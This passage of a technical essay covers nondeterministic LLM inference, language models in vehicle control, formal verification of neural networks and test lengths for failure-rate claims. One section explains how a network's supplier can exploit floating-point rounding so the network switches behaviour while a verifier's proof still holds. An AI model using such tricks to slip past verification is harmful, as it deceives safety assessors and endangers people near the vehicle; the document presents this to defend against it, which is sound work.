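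These measurements are enough for a rough estimate. The share of positions with a gap below a small number x is about ρx, where ρ lies between 0.06 and 0.17. Only half of the changes go in the direction that favours the runner-up, so if Δ is the size of the change, the chance of a swap at each token is about

p = ½ × ρ × Δ.

With ρ = 0.1 and Δ = 0.063, the chance p of a swap at each token is about 0.003. The chance of at least one swap in an answer of L tokens is 1 − (1 − p)^L, which is 27 per cent for 100 tokens and 96 per cent for 1,000. Cooper and colleagues did this calculation with the full range of gaps and changes, and their predictions were typically 1.5 times the rates they observed. Depending on the problem set, 31 to 100 per cent of the problems in their tests got different answer text on at least one pair of GPU types.

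By the same estimate, higher-precision arithmetic reduces the problem but does not remove it. Making Δ ten times smaller makes swaps ten times rarer, but only identical arithmetic brings Δ to zero.

Changing one token can change everything after it, because the model scores each new token based on the tokens already written. Thinking Machines gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 gave it as "New York City", both of which are true. The 992 answers then diverged from one another at later tokens.

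### How much the answers differ

Differences in wording may not matter if the conclusion stays the same, so Yuan and colleagues tested whether the conclusion changes. They ran four models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics and programming problems using greedy decoding. They tested each model on each set under 12 configurations, which combined two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests.

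The least stable case was a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, tested on 30 problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. The paper's summary gives up to 9 per cent variation in accuracy and a difference of 9,000 tokens in output length. Its tables list these figures as standard deviations across the 12 configurations, so the extremes lie further apart. With a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points, the best and worst of the 12 results must differ by at least 17 points, and a developer who ran the test once could have reported either as the model's score. A model of similar size that answers without long reasoning varied much less on the same problems, with standard deviations of 1.7 points and about 200 tokens.

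Longer answers have more points at which the two most likely tokens can swap rank, and the reasoning models also often gave those tokens nearly equal probabilities. In one case, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. Under another configuration, "have" ranked first with 46.65 per cent, and "know" had 46.64 per cent.

Yuan and colleagues propose a remedy called LayerCast, which uses 32-bit arithmetic, where neighbouring numbers between 8 and 16 are about a millionth apart. Running the whole model in 32 bits doubles memory use and run time compared with bfloat16. LayerCast stores the weights in 16 bits and converts each layer's weights to 32 bits just before using them, which needs 34 per cent less memory than a full 32-bit model. When the same reasoning model was tested on a larger set of mathematics problems, more than 90 per cent of answers diverged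 in bfloat16, compared with fewer than 3.4 per cent with LayerCast.

### What identical output costs

A server can also fix the order of addition. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a GPU, and a batch-invariant kernel adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With such kernels, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. These kernels are slower because they cannot always use the fastest method for each batch. In a separate test with a smaller model, Thinking Machines needed 26 seconds for 1,000 short answers with ordinary kernels, 55 seconds with their first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after they improved one kernel. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported a 34 per cent overhead for its own version, compared with 61.5 per cent for the 42-second run.

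In 2026, Zhao and colleagues measured a much larger slowdown. One generation step for a batch of 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary kernels, 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels, and 32.6 with their own system. Their system uses the ordinary kernels but always gives them a batch of the same size, filling empty places with dummy tokens, and it reads new prompts one at a time. This suits a busy server, but with only one active request, the system was slower than batch-invariant kernels once the batch had more than 64 places.

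Another approach is to check the output afterwards. In *LLM-42* (2026), the server generates tokens quickly with ordinary kernels, recomputes them in a fixed order, and discards any that differ. The paper reports that with batch-invariant kernels, a single request that needed identical output forced its whole batch through the slow kernels and cut throughput by 56 per cent. Checking afterwards limits most of the slowdown to the requests that need identical output. But discarding tokens adds delays at unpredictable times, which would make it harder for a vehicle to meet a deadline for every decision.

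Turning on a deterministic mode does not guarantee identical output. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the deterministic modes of two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. They varied the batch, how the server split a long prompt, and whether it reused stored work from an earlier request. vLLM's mode gave identical scores in all 784 comparisons for a Llama model. For a Gemma model, it failed some comparisons of every kind, and none of the 90 comparisons matched when the server split the prompt differently. These failures are not necessarily bugs, since the modes guarantee less than users may assume. vLLM's documentation, *Batch Invariance*, still describes its mode as beta.

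Qin and colleagues built a server and gave a machine-checked proof that batching and stored work cannot change its scores. Its results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It generates text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but more slowly than the ordinary modes. The proof assumes that the GPU and compiler work correctly, and it covers one model on one fixed hardware and software configuration.

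### Language models in the control loop

The shuttle's language model is fictional, but similar models already influence how real vehicles move. Many are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images, usually together with text, into movements. Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026) reports that the Chinese carmaker XPENG began fully rolling out such a model in September 2026. According to Centrum.cz's *Volkswagen nechává digitální mozek aut pro Čínu dodávat Xpeng*, Volkswagen is the first manufacturer other than XPENG to put the model into series production. The Volkswagen car that uses it has a level 2 assistant, which a human driver must supervise.

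XPENG (2026) describes a three-layer system for its cars and its humanoid robot, IRON. The VLA, in the middle layer, reacts to the surroundings in real time. A slower planner above it, which also uses a vision-language model, works out longer tasks, and a system below it controls the body and its power supply. The shuttle's language model is more like the planner than the VLA because it only chooses manoeuvres.

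Researchers have also put such models on the road. NVIDIA tested the model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) on a vehicle, where it took 99 milliseconds to make a decision. *Efficient Block-Layer Parallel Inference for Vision-Language-Action on Hybrid Architectures* (2026) describes running VLAs in a real vehicle alongside Autoware, an open-source driving program.

*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) had general-purpose models steer a Toyota Corolla around a 127-metre course of cones in a car park. The models ran in their vendors' applications on a laptop connected to the internet through a phone. GPT-6 Astra finished the course on its second attempt, and none of the other three models got past 45 per cent. A car that gets its commands from a vendor's shared server is exposed to all the sources of variation described so far, because other users' requests can affect the rounding. Most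 production systems avoid this by running the model on board.

### Random noise inside a driving model

Setting the temperature to zero affects only how a model picks tokens. Many driving and robot models instead produce movements with a diffusion policy or a closely related method, flow matching. Both start from random numbers and turn them into a movement in several steps.

Alpamayo-R1 first writes a short text that explains what the car should do. A second network then produces the path as 64 pairs of numbers, one acceleration and one curvature for every tenth of a second. It starts with 128 random numbers from a bell curve, which together form a₀, and changes them repeatedly:

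a_(t+δ) = a_t + δ × v(a_t, o, r)

Here o is what the car observes, r is the text, and v is the network's output, which gives the direction of the next change. With the default δ of 0.1, the path is finished after ten steps. A different a₀ can lead to a different path, even if the images and text are the same.

A simplified case shows why designers accept this. Suppose one number describes the path around an obstacle, with +1 for passing on the left, −1 for passing on the right and 0 for driving straight into it. Human drivers in the training data passed on each side equally often. A network trained to predict their average would output 0. A flow-matching network moves positive starting numbers towards +1 and negative ones towards −1, so the vehicle always passes on one side or the other.

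An engineer can make this network repeatable by storing the seed that produced the starting number. Starting every run from 0, the average of the noise, would also make the network deterministic, but it would be less safe than the random version. By symmetry, the network would not move the number either way, and the car would hit the obstacle. Storing the seed also has a weakness near the dividing line, since starting numbers of 0.01 and −0.01 lead to opposite sides of the obstacle.

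### Sensors and timing

Sensor noise, by contrast, changes the input. The number of photons a camera counts varies from one exposure to the next, so two photographs of the same parked shuttle differ slightly in many pixels. A detector can give different outputs for these two photographs and still be repeatable. An engineer can repeat an input exactly by replaying a stored image, but a test driver can't do so by repeating a manoeuvre on a track.

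Timing also changes the input. Suppose the shuttle's camera takes 30 images a second and the planner uses the latest one available. At 5 m/s the shuttle moves 17 centimetres between images. If an image arrives a millisecond too late, the planner uses the previous one, in which every person appears 17 centimetres further away. Small delays like this are normal. *A Hierarchical Test Platform for Vision Language Model (VLM)-Integrated Real-World Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that, in a real vehicle, the component that writes the model's prompt took 5.84 milliseconds on average and up to nearly 20.

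Systems with parts that run at different speeds are especially sensitive to small delays. The model in *AutoMoT* (2026) can produce a new action every 37 milliseconds because it doesn't repeat its slower reasoning each time. Each action uses the latest finished round of reasoning. A tiny delay can determine whether that is the newest round or the one before, and the two may recommend different actions.

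Longer delays matter because the vehicle keeps moving while the model works. In an early run of DrivingBench, the car travelled 2.4 metres while the model was planning, and the software then rejected a turn that had been valid when planning began. DrivingBench then added a timestamp and the age of the image to every response, but acting on outdated images remained a common cause of failure. In *RT-VLA* (2026), a faster model completed a route in 3.25 seconds, when the slower model it was derived from was still changing lanes. The faster model is also a different network, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from speed alone.

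### The training computer and the one on board

Developers usually train and test a model on large GPUs in a data centre, while the vehicle carries a smaller chip with less memory. Batch-invariant kernels do not ensure that both produce the same output. Thinking Machines note that a different GPU or software version may give different numbers, and the systems from Zhao and colleagues and from Qin and colleagues do not guarantee identical results across hardware either. Cooper and colleagues got identical bits from three types of NVIDIA GPU for the matrix multiplications that make up most of a language model's work. They used only additions and multiplications whose results a public standard defines exactly. However, one answer in their tests still diverged because of an operation they had not replaced.

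Software can also introduce differences. Some programs try out several versions of each kernel when they start and keep the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues repeated this search on the same GPU, it selected a different version for one of nine matrix sizes, because two versions were almost equally fast. A shuttle that ran this search every morning might calculate differently after a restart. The same researchers traced one apparent hardware effect to the current date, which was included in a model's standard prompt. A test that ran past midnight therefore gave the model a different input, and the answers changed on up to 37.6 per cent of the problems.

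Developers also deliberately alter the model to make it fast enough. *FlashDrive* (2026) stores each weight of Alpamayo 1.5, a model with 10 billion parameters, in 4 bits. Together with other changes, this cuts the time per decision from 717 to 151 milliseconds on a workstation GPU. At top speed, the shuttle would travel 3.6 metres during the longer delay and 0.8 metres during the shorter one. To measure accuracy, the researchers had the model propose six paths and measured the distance between the path a human driver had followed and the closest of the six. The average distance changed by only about 8 centimetres, and collisions in simulation became rarer.

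This is good evidence that the faster model drives about as well on average, but weaker evidence about any particular scene, because an average change of 8 centimetres can include large changes in a few scenes. As with a new software version, test results for the original model do not automatically apply to the faster one.

Whenever carmakers move a model to another chip, they face the question of whether it will behave the same there. Sia (2026) reports in *XPENG Introduces TuringPAI, Bringing Second-Generation VLA Models to Orin-X Chips* that XPENG has developed a way to run its newer models on a chip other than its own. According to Centrum.cz, XPENG's own chip meets ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, up to its strictest level. The chip's rating does not show whether a model behaves the same on both chips.

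### What changes on a dedicated board

If the shuttle runs its language model on its own computer board, which handles one request at a time, the largest cause of variation on shared servers disappears, and the developer doesn't need slow batch-invariant kernels. Most of the other causes remain, but the developer can control or record them.

| Cause of variation | On a dedicated board | What the developer can do |
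|---|---|---|
| Other users change the batch size | Disappears | Nothing |
| Stored work from earlier requests | Remains if the software reuses it | Save it with the log, or clear it before each decision |
| Kernel selection at start-up | Remains | Select once and store the choice |
| Random tokens or starting noise | Remains if the model uses them | Record the seed |
| Sensor noise | Remains | Record the exact image |
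| Message timing | Remains | Record which messages each decision used |
| Tests on a different chip | Remains | Repeat the tests on the board |

Reusing stored calculations can also make output vary, and this cause is easy to overlook. Driving models process nearly the same scene many times a second, so FlashDrive saves time by reusing some calculations from the previous moment. The current answer then depends slightly on what the model processed before. When Qin and colleagues compared answers with and without stored calculations, vLLM in its ordinary mode produced identical scores in only 3 of 14 cases for each of the two models they tested.

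A board can also batch its own inputs. If it processes images from six cameras together, a camera failure reduces the batch size to five and changes the rounding for the remaining images. The effect is probably small compared with losing a camera, but an engineer who replays the incident with six images would not get the same numbers.

### What exact repeatability is good for

If the shuttle's output is repeatable, investigators can replay an incident. Suppose the shuttle drove towards a person and braked late. With a complete log, investigators can reproduce the decision on an identical board and then change one thing at a time. If they remove a shadow from the image and the language model's output changes to "wait", they know that the shadow made the difference, because nothing else varied.

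The log has to be exact, which takes storage space. A colour image with a million pixels occupies about 3 megabytes, so one camera that takes ten images a second fills roughly 110 gigabytes an hour. Ordinary video compression would reduce this greatly, but it alters the pixels, so the replay would no longer have the original input. The shuttle could keep exact images for only the last few minutes and save them permanently when it brakes hard.

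Repeatability also helps with regression tests, in which developers run old and new versions of the software on the same recorded scenes and look for differences. If the output is repeatable, every difference comes from the new version; otherwise, developers have to separate real changes from rounding differences. In the bfloat16 tests by Cooper and colleagues, up to 25 per cent of answers changed between runs on the same GPU only because the batches were different.

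Reproducing an output does not show whether it is right. As Qin and colleagues point out, a program that returned zero for every score would be deterministic. A replay also does not show what the model would do with a similar input, such as an image in which the person stands half a metre further to the left.

Exact repeatability can hide the fact that a decision was close. When rounding alone changes the shuttle's choice from "wait" to "proceed", the two options had almost the same score, and a slightly different description of the scene could also have changed the choice. Fixing the order of addition makes the choice the same in every replay but leaves the scores just as close. To detect such cases, a developer has to record the gap between the top two scores along with the choice. Even a large gap gives only limited reassurance, because it describes one scene and the scores could change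 sharply in the next.

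## Proving a bound on a neural network

However many inputs a tester tries, the network's answer to the next one may be wrong. Formal verification uses mathematics to cover every input in a region at once, including inputs nobody has tried. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the usual statement of the problem. Given a network f, a region R of inputs and a set U of unsafe outputs, show that

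f(x) is not in U, for every x in R.

This is the "always" form of bounded behaviour, with every output outside U counted as safe. The region R may be much smaller than the operational design domain, and the proof covers only R.

A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs. It returns a proof, a counterexample (an input in R with an unsafe output) or no answer. A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of a false claim, and complete if it proves or refutes every claim given enough time. Verifiers for large networks are usually sound but incomplete.

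### Ranges instead of numbers

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, replaces each input with a range and works out the range of every later value, layer by layer. Take a network with two inputs and one hidden unit:

h = max(0, 2a − b)

y = 3h − 1

Let a lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and b between 0.1 and 0.3. The smallest value of 2a − b combines the smallest a with the largest b, which gives 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Its largest value is 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. Both are positive, so taking the maximum with zero changes nothing, and h lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The output y therefore lies between 0.5 and 2.3. If the requirement is that y stay positive, this calculation proves it for all of the infinitely many inputs in these ranges.

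Interval propagation gives an exact range in this case, but the range is usually too wide. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and a network computes p = max(0, x), q = max(0, −x) and y = p + q. Then y is the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1. Interval propagation finds that p and q each lie between 0 and 1 and concludes that y could reach 2, because it ignores the fact that p is zero whenever q is positive. It therefore can't prove that y stays below 1.5, even though this is true. In a network with many layers, the excess width builds up until the ranges are useless.

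An exact method splits the problem into cases. If x is positive, q is zero, and if x is negative, p is zero. In both cases, y is at most 1. This works because a rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), is linear once the sign of z is known. But n units with unknown signs can produce up to 2ⁿ cases.

Better bounds reduce the number of cases. For x between −1 and 1, p is at most (x + 1)/2 and q is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and gives 1, which proves the claim without any splitting. This method is called linear bound propagation. Other tools use zonotopes, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines as the points c + Gε, where c is a centre, the columns of G are fixed directions, and each entry of ε ranges from −1 to 1. Zonotopes preserve the relationship between values that depend on the same entry of ε, which separate intervals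 lose.

Branch-and-bound combines the two ideas. The verifier first uses a fast method to compute bounds for the whole region. If they don't settle the question, it splits on the sign of one unit or cuts the input region in two, then computes new bounds for each part. It drops the parts it has settled and continues with the rest.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied an exact method to a realistic safety function, the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Early versions of ACAS Xu looked up their advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified avionics hardware. Developers explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five possible advisories: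 "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers, so checking every combination of signs would mean about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden units. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It temporarily allows a ReLU's output not to match its input, corrects the mismatch, and splits a unit into two cases only after several corrections. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10 per cent of the units was often enough for the bounds to determine the signs of all the others.

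Two of the ten properties tested concern encounters with another aircraft directly ahead. Reluplex proved on 42 networks that the advice in these encounters is never "clear of conflict". A third property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it on 41 networks in a total of four and a half days and ran out of time on the other four. It also found an input on which one network disagreed with the lookup table, an error that the developers planned to correct by retraining.

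Another property failed on 35 networks, but the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away, and the property had not accounted for this. So the first attempt at a specification can be wrong even with five inputs, each with a clear physical meaning.

Katz and colleagues also proved that the verification problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete, by building networks that encode logic puzzles. Suppose a puzzle contains the condition that at least one of three statements is true, and let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be 1 for true and 0 for false. The expression

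1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A network can compute this for n conditions and add up the results, and the total reaches n only if some assignment satisfies them all. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and no known algorithm does that. The result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out a quick proof for a particular trained network.

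### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 questions about ACAS Xu, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch-and-bound on a GPU. It had these results on a selection of the tests:

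| Network | Size | Claim to prove | Proved | Refuted | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 parameters | Advice meets a stated rule | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Classifiers for small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small pixel changes leave the label the same | 127 | 33 | 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | The same, for changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values | 18 | 0 | 18 |
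| Simplified YOLO object detector | Images of 52 by 52 pixels | At least one box still finds the object | 66 | 0 | 72 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Small pixel changes leave the label the same | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| Road-sign classifiers with two-valued weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | The same | 0 | 36 | 45 |

Size alone does not determine how hard a network is to verify. The winner settled every question about the network with 138 million parameters but failed on 77 of 200 questions about transformers roughly two thousand times smaller. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, multiply varying quantities together and use functions that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The organisers of several tests had removed the easy questions, so the share of questions solved is not a general success rate. Another tool reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, but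 this test contains few claims known to be false, so it would rarely expose an unsound verifier.

Verifiers make mistakes. The competition recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported results for the tool in fourth place and one for the winner. An authority that relied on a proof would need evidence about the program that produced it, as with any other development tool. It would help if verifiers had to output their proofs in a form that a separate program can check, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal.

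Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this can reduce its accuracy. Easier proofs would not justify a pedestrian detector that misses more people. One of the competition's classifiers, trained to withstand changes of up to 2 levels out of 255 in each pixel value, labels 83.5 per cent of test images correctly. A verifier can prove that the label withstands those changes for 66 per cent of the images. For a network of the same design trained to withstand 8 levels, the figures fall to 57 and 35 per cent.

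These methods are still far from bounding a whole language model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) bounds the behaviour of attention, the mechanism that weighs earlier tokens against each other, in individual layers of GPT-2. That model has 124 million parameters, and the driving model Alpamayo 1.5 is about 80 times as large. The experiment used five text samples. The bounds hold for small changes around each sample and do not extend to the text the model goes on to write.

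### When the network steers

Each output of a network that controls a vehicle affects its next input, so a proof about one output does not show that the vehicle stays safe. Closed-loop reachability analysis starts from a set of possible states, bounds the network's outputs for that set, and uses a model of the physics to bound the states one step later. It repeats this for as many steps as the claim requires and checks that no set overlaps an unsafe region. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) treats this as a separate class of problem, where the specification concerns the states of the physical system.

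Small errors grow quickly in such a loop. Suppose a small network sets the shuttle's speed once a second as it approaches a stop line, and the speed in metres per second is always a quarter of the remaining distance in metres. The remaining distance therefore shrinks by a quarter each second. If the shuttle starts between 8 and 12 metres from the line, it is between 2.5 and 3.8 metres away after four seconds.

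Interval propagation gives a speed between 2 and 3 m/s for the first second. It subtracts the highest speed from the shortest distance and the lowest speed from the longest, which puts the shuttle between 5 and 10 metres away. The range is 2.5 to 8.75 metres after the second second and 0.3 to 8.1 metres after the third. After the fourth, the lower end is −1.7 metres, so the analysis cannot rule out that the shuttle crosses the line. The network commands the highest speed only at the longest distance, and a useful method has to track how speed depends on distance.

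For small controllers, the physical model can be a greater obstacle to a proof than the network. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), a branch-and-bound tool tightened its bounds on the physics throughout the standard control benchmarks and never needed to split a unit of the network. In one benchmark, a wheeled vehicle whose controller has 500 units, the first pass left the signs of only seven undecided. These tests ran on a single workstation, but the paper's experiments with images as input took 120 hours on a data-centre GPU.

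An engineer can look for a set of safe states that the vehicle never leaves, rather than follow the vehicle step by step. If every state in the set leads to another state in the set, one proof about a single step covers all later steps. VNN-COMP included 12 networks meant to describe such sets, for control tasks with two to six state variables. The winning tool proved that six of them did and that the other six did not.

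All these proofs apply to the physical model, not the vehicle. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, on the stability of a small drone, the model of the drone's motion is itself a trained network. The winner settled all 80 questions, but how closely that network matches a real drone has to be measured. For the shuttle, a proof that assumes dry ground and good brakes would not cover a wet slope with worn brakes.

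### Rounding can break a proof

Most proofs assume that a network computes with exact numbers, but the onboard computer rounds them. The verifier usually rounds its calculations too. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic is typically at least ten times slower, and they acknowledged that their safeguards against rounding errors did not guarantee soundness.

In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216, so subtracting 16,777,216 from the result leaves 0 instead of 1. If the computer subtracts first and then adds 1, it gets 1. Someone who supplies a network's weights could build this sum into a unit and use the result to switch the network to different behaviour. A proof in exact arithmetic would cover only the case in which the unit gives 1.

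Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behavior accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. They argue that computing a bound on the output that the deployed computer produces is much harder than computing a bound on the exact output, which many verifiers can do.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) constructed images that exploit rounding errors to defeat a verifier's guarantee without altering the network. But to mislead CROWN, a forerunner of the 2026 winner, they had to change the network's weights or structure. Zombori and colleagues attacked an exact verifier in *Fooling a complete neural network verifier*.

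These attacks show what can go wrong when someone looks for the weak point, but give little indication of how often ordinary rounding invalidates a proof. A port operator that buys a detector's weights from an unknown supplier should worry about deliberate attacks, while a developer who trains the detector in-house mainly has to deal with ordinary rounding, which a safety margin can cover.

### A margin makes small variations harmless

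Suppose a verifier proves that, in exact arithmetic, an output stays at least m above its limit throughout a region of inputs, and that no permitted chip, number format or order of addition can move the output more than e from its exact value. The computed output then stays at least m − e above the limit. If m is greater than e, every run gives the same decision, even when the computed values differ slightly. If the decision depends on which of two scores is higher, m is the gap between them and must be greater than 2e, because each score can move by up to e.

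In the example with inputs a and b, the output y was at least 0.5 and had to be positive, so m is 0.5. If a computer rounds the inputs and every intermediate result to bfloat16, the errors add up to less than 0.05 in the worst case, so the computed y is always above 0.45. One run might give 0.52 and another 0.49, but both are positive, so the developer can rely on the bound without needing identical outputs.

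Finding e for a large network is harder, because a worst-case estimate grows with every layer and can exceed the margin. *TAO* (2025), a method for checking neural network calculations done on someone else's computer, accepts results within a tolerance instead of requiring identical bits. It combines mathematical error bounds with narrower limits based on measured errors. The measured limits are practical for catching a dishonest operator, but a safety proof needs a limit that the error can never exceed. Jia and Rinard suggest either modelling the rounding conservatively or using quantized networks, which avoid floating-point numbers. If a network does all its sums in whole numbers, and none grows too large for the format, the order of addition does not change the result.

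If a detector's score rises gradually from "nobody" to "person", some inputs will score so close to the threshold that rounding can change the result. The developer can count every score within the rounding error bound e below the threshold as a detection. Rounding may then cause an unnecessary stop, but it cannot make the detector miss a person whose exact score reaches the threshold.

### Why free text has no such margin

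A language model's whole answer stays the same only if the top token leads by more than the numerical error at every position. A long answer is likely to contain several near-ties, and once one token changes, margins proved for the original text no longer apply. If the model picks tokens at random, it can still pick a lower-scoring token even when the margin is large.

The number of possible inputs is another obstacle. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that this number grows exponentially with the length of the text, and that in the worst case a verifier that can only run the model may have to try every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens. The paper also rejects limiting how fast a model's output can change with its input. Such limits compound from layer to layer. If each of 30 layers can double a difference, the combined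 limit allows it to grow a billionfold. Tight limits would also prevent the sharp shifts of attention that some tasks need.

The shuttle's developer could avoid both problems by giving up free text. Suppose the scene description has six fields with ten possible values each, and the model answers with one token that stands for a manoeuvre. There are a million possible inputs, and at a tenth of a second each, a computer can run them all in about 28 hours. For every input, the developer can check the choice against a rule and record the gap between the top two scores. However, a lookup table of the million answers would do the same job, and the shuttle would lose any benefit of a model that can read an unforeseen description.

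### No formula for a pedestrian

Every proof so far needed a mathematical description of the unsafe outputs. ACAS Xu had one because its networks replace existing lookup tables. *MLEAP Final Report*, which Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues wrote for EASA as outside contractors, explains that the aim is a model that completely fits those tables. The shuttle's detector has no such reference, and nobody can write "contains a pedestrian" as a formula over pixels. A faster verifier would not help, because it would still have no formal property to check.

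Most researchers work around this by proving local robustness. They take an image a person has labelled and prove that no small change to the pixels alters the network's answer. For a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, even changes of at most one level per pixel produce about 10⁴⁷⁷¹ variants. A proof that covers all of them rules out the invisible changes that flipped the detector's answer in the earlier example.

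But the set contains only near-copies of one picture. If the person takes a step to the left, many pixels change by large amounts and the new image falls outside the set. One VNN-COMP benchmark is meant to represent a physical change by moving a camera through an indoor scene. The winner proved 93 of its 100 claims, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. At top speed, the shuttle moves 17,000 times that distance between two camera images. A robust detector can also be wrong, since one that reports no people in every image is perfectly robust.

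A second network can describe the inputs in more meaningful terms, such as vehicles and metres. In another VNN-COMP benchmark, a generator turns five numbers into a picture of a vehicle ahead. One number sets the distance and the other four vary the surroundings. Each claim is that, for every combination of these numbers within a small range, the network being tested estimates nearly the right distance from the picture. The winner proved 8 of the 21 claims and refuted 12. These proofs cover only pictures the generator can produce, and no proof shows that these include pictures taken through a wet lens at dusk.

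Partial specifications constrain a network's output without defining the object. Collins Aerospace contributed networks to the competition that estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. No formula gives the right answer, but engineers can require the estimate to move in the right direction when certain sensor readings change, and to stay within an expected range for given readings. For the shuttle, they could require that the reported distance to a person never be negative and that a nearer person occupy a larger box. Any violation is definitely an error, but a detector could satisfy every such rule and still miss a crouching worker, so these proofs support a claim about detection without establishing it.

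For the shuttle, it is most useful to verify the part that decides what to do with a detection. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) do this in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* for an illustrative robot that inspects a nuclear store. A safety controller slows the robot when the radiation reading passes one threshold and halts it at a higher one. Because the rules refer to only a few readings and modes, they can use model checking, which examines every sequence of events that a model of the controller allows. They take the radiation reading as given.

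An engineer could do the same for the rules that turn the shuttle's detections into braking commands. Position, speed and stopping distance are all numbers, so the claim is easy to write down: if the detector reports every person within 20 metres, with a position error of at most half a metre, the shuttle stops before reaching anyone. Even a complete proof guarantees this only when the detector meets that condition. Whether it does so often enough depends on the port, its weather and the people who work there, and the developer can find out only by collecting images and counting the misses.

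## How much testing a failure-rate claim needs

Suppose a component fails with the same probability p in every trial, and the trials are independent. It then passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A developer who wants to rule out a failure probability of p or more with 95 per cent confidence needs a test so long that a component that bad would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing all of it:

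(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p.

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure probability is below a small value p takes about 3/p trials without a failure, because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p. For a failure probability below one in a thousand, that is about 3,000 trials.

Aviation's strictest limit is 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. If each operating hour counts as a trial, supporting that claim requires about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years for one airplane flying continuously. A thousand airplanes that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need a thousand years. The shuttle's limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour requires 30 million hours, which would take ten shuttles 600 years.

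The 95 per cent confidence level means that if the true failure rate were at the limit or worse, a test of this length would end without a failure at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that the rate is below the limit, which also depends on how plausible low rates were before the test began.

Each failure during the test raises the number of trials the developer needs, to 4.7 ÷ p after one failure and 6.3 ÷ p after two. In practice engineers usually fix the cause, and strictly speaking the count then starts again, because the rule applies to one unchanged version of the system. The trials must also come from the operating profile, the mix of situations the system meets in service, so three thousand trips on a dry afternoon don't bound the failure rate for the port in winter.

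### Three attempts to shorten the test

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated for NASA how long it would take to see a highly reliable system fail in testing. Their example is a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing on a ten-hour flight, which gives a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. The first failure would take 1.14 million years on average with one copy under test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

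Butler and Finelli then looked for ways to shorten the testing. With a reliability growth model, engineers record how the failure rate falls as they remove bugs, then extrapolate the trend. Butler and Finelli did this for six programs from an earlier experiment. In one, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth, and the trend would reach the target after 23 fixes. But the remaining bugs show up less and less often, so testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd. The other programs would need between 45,000 and 680,000 years, even on the generous assumption that the trend continued that far.

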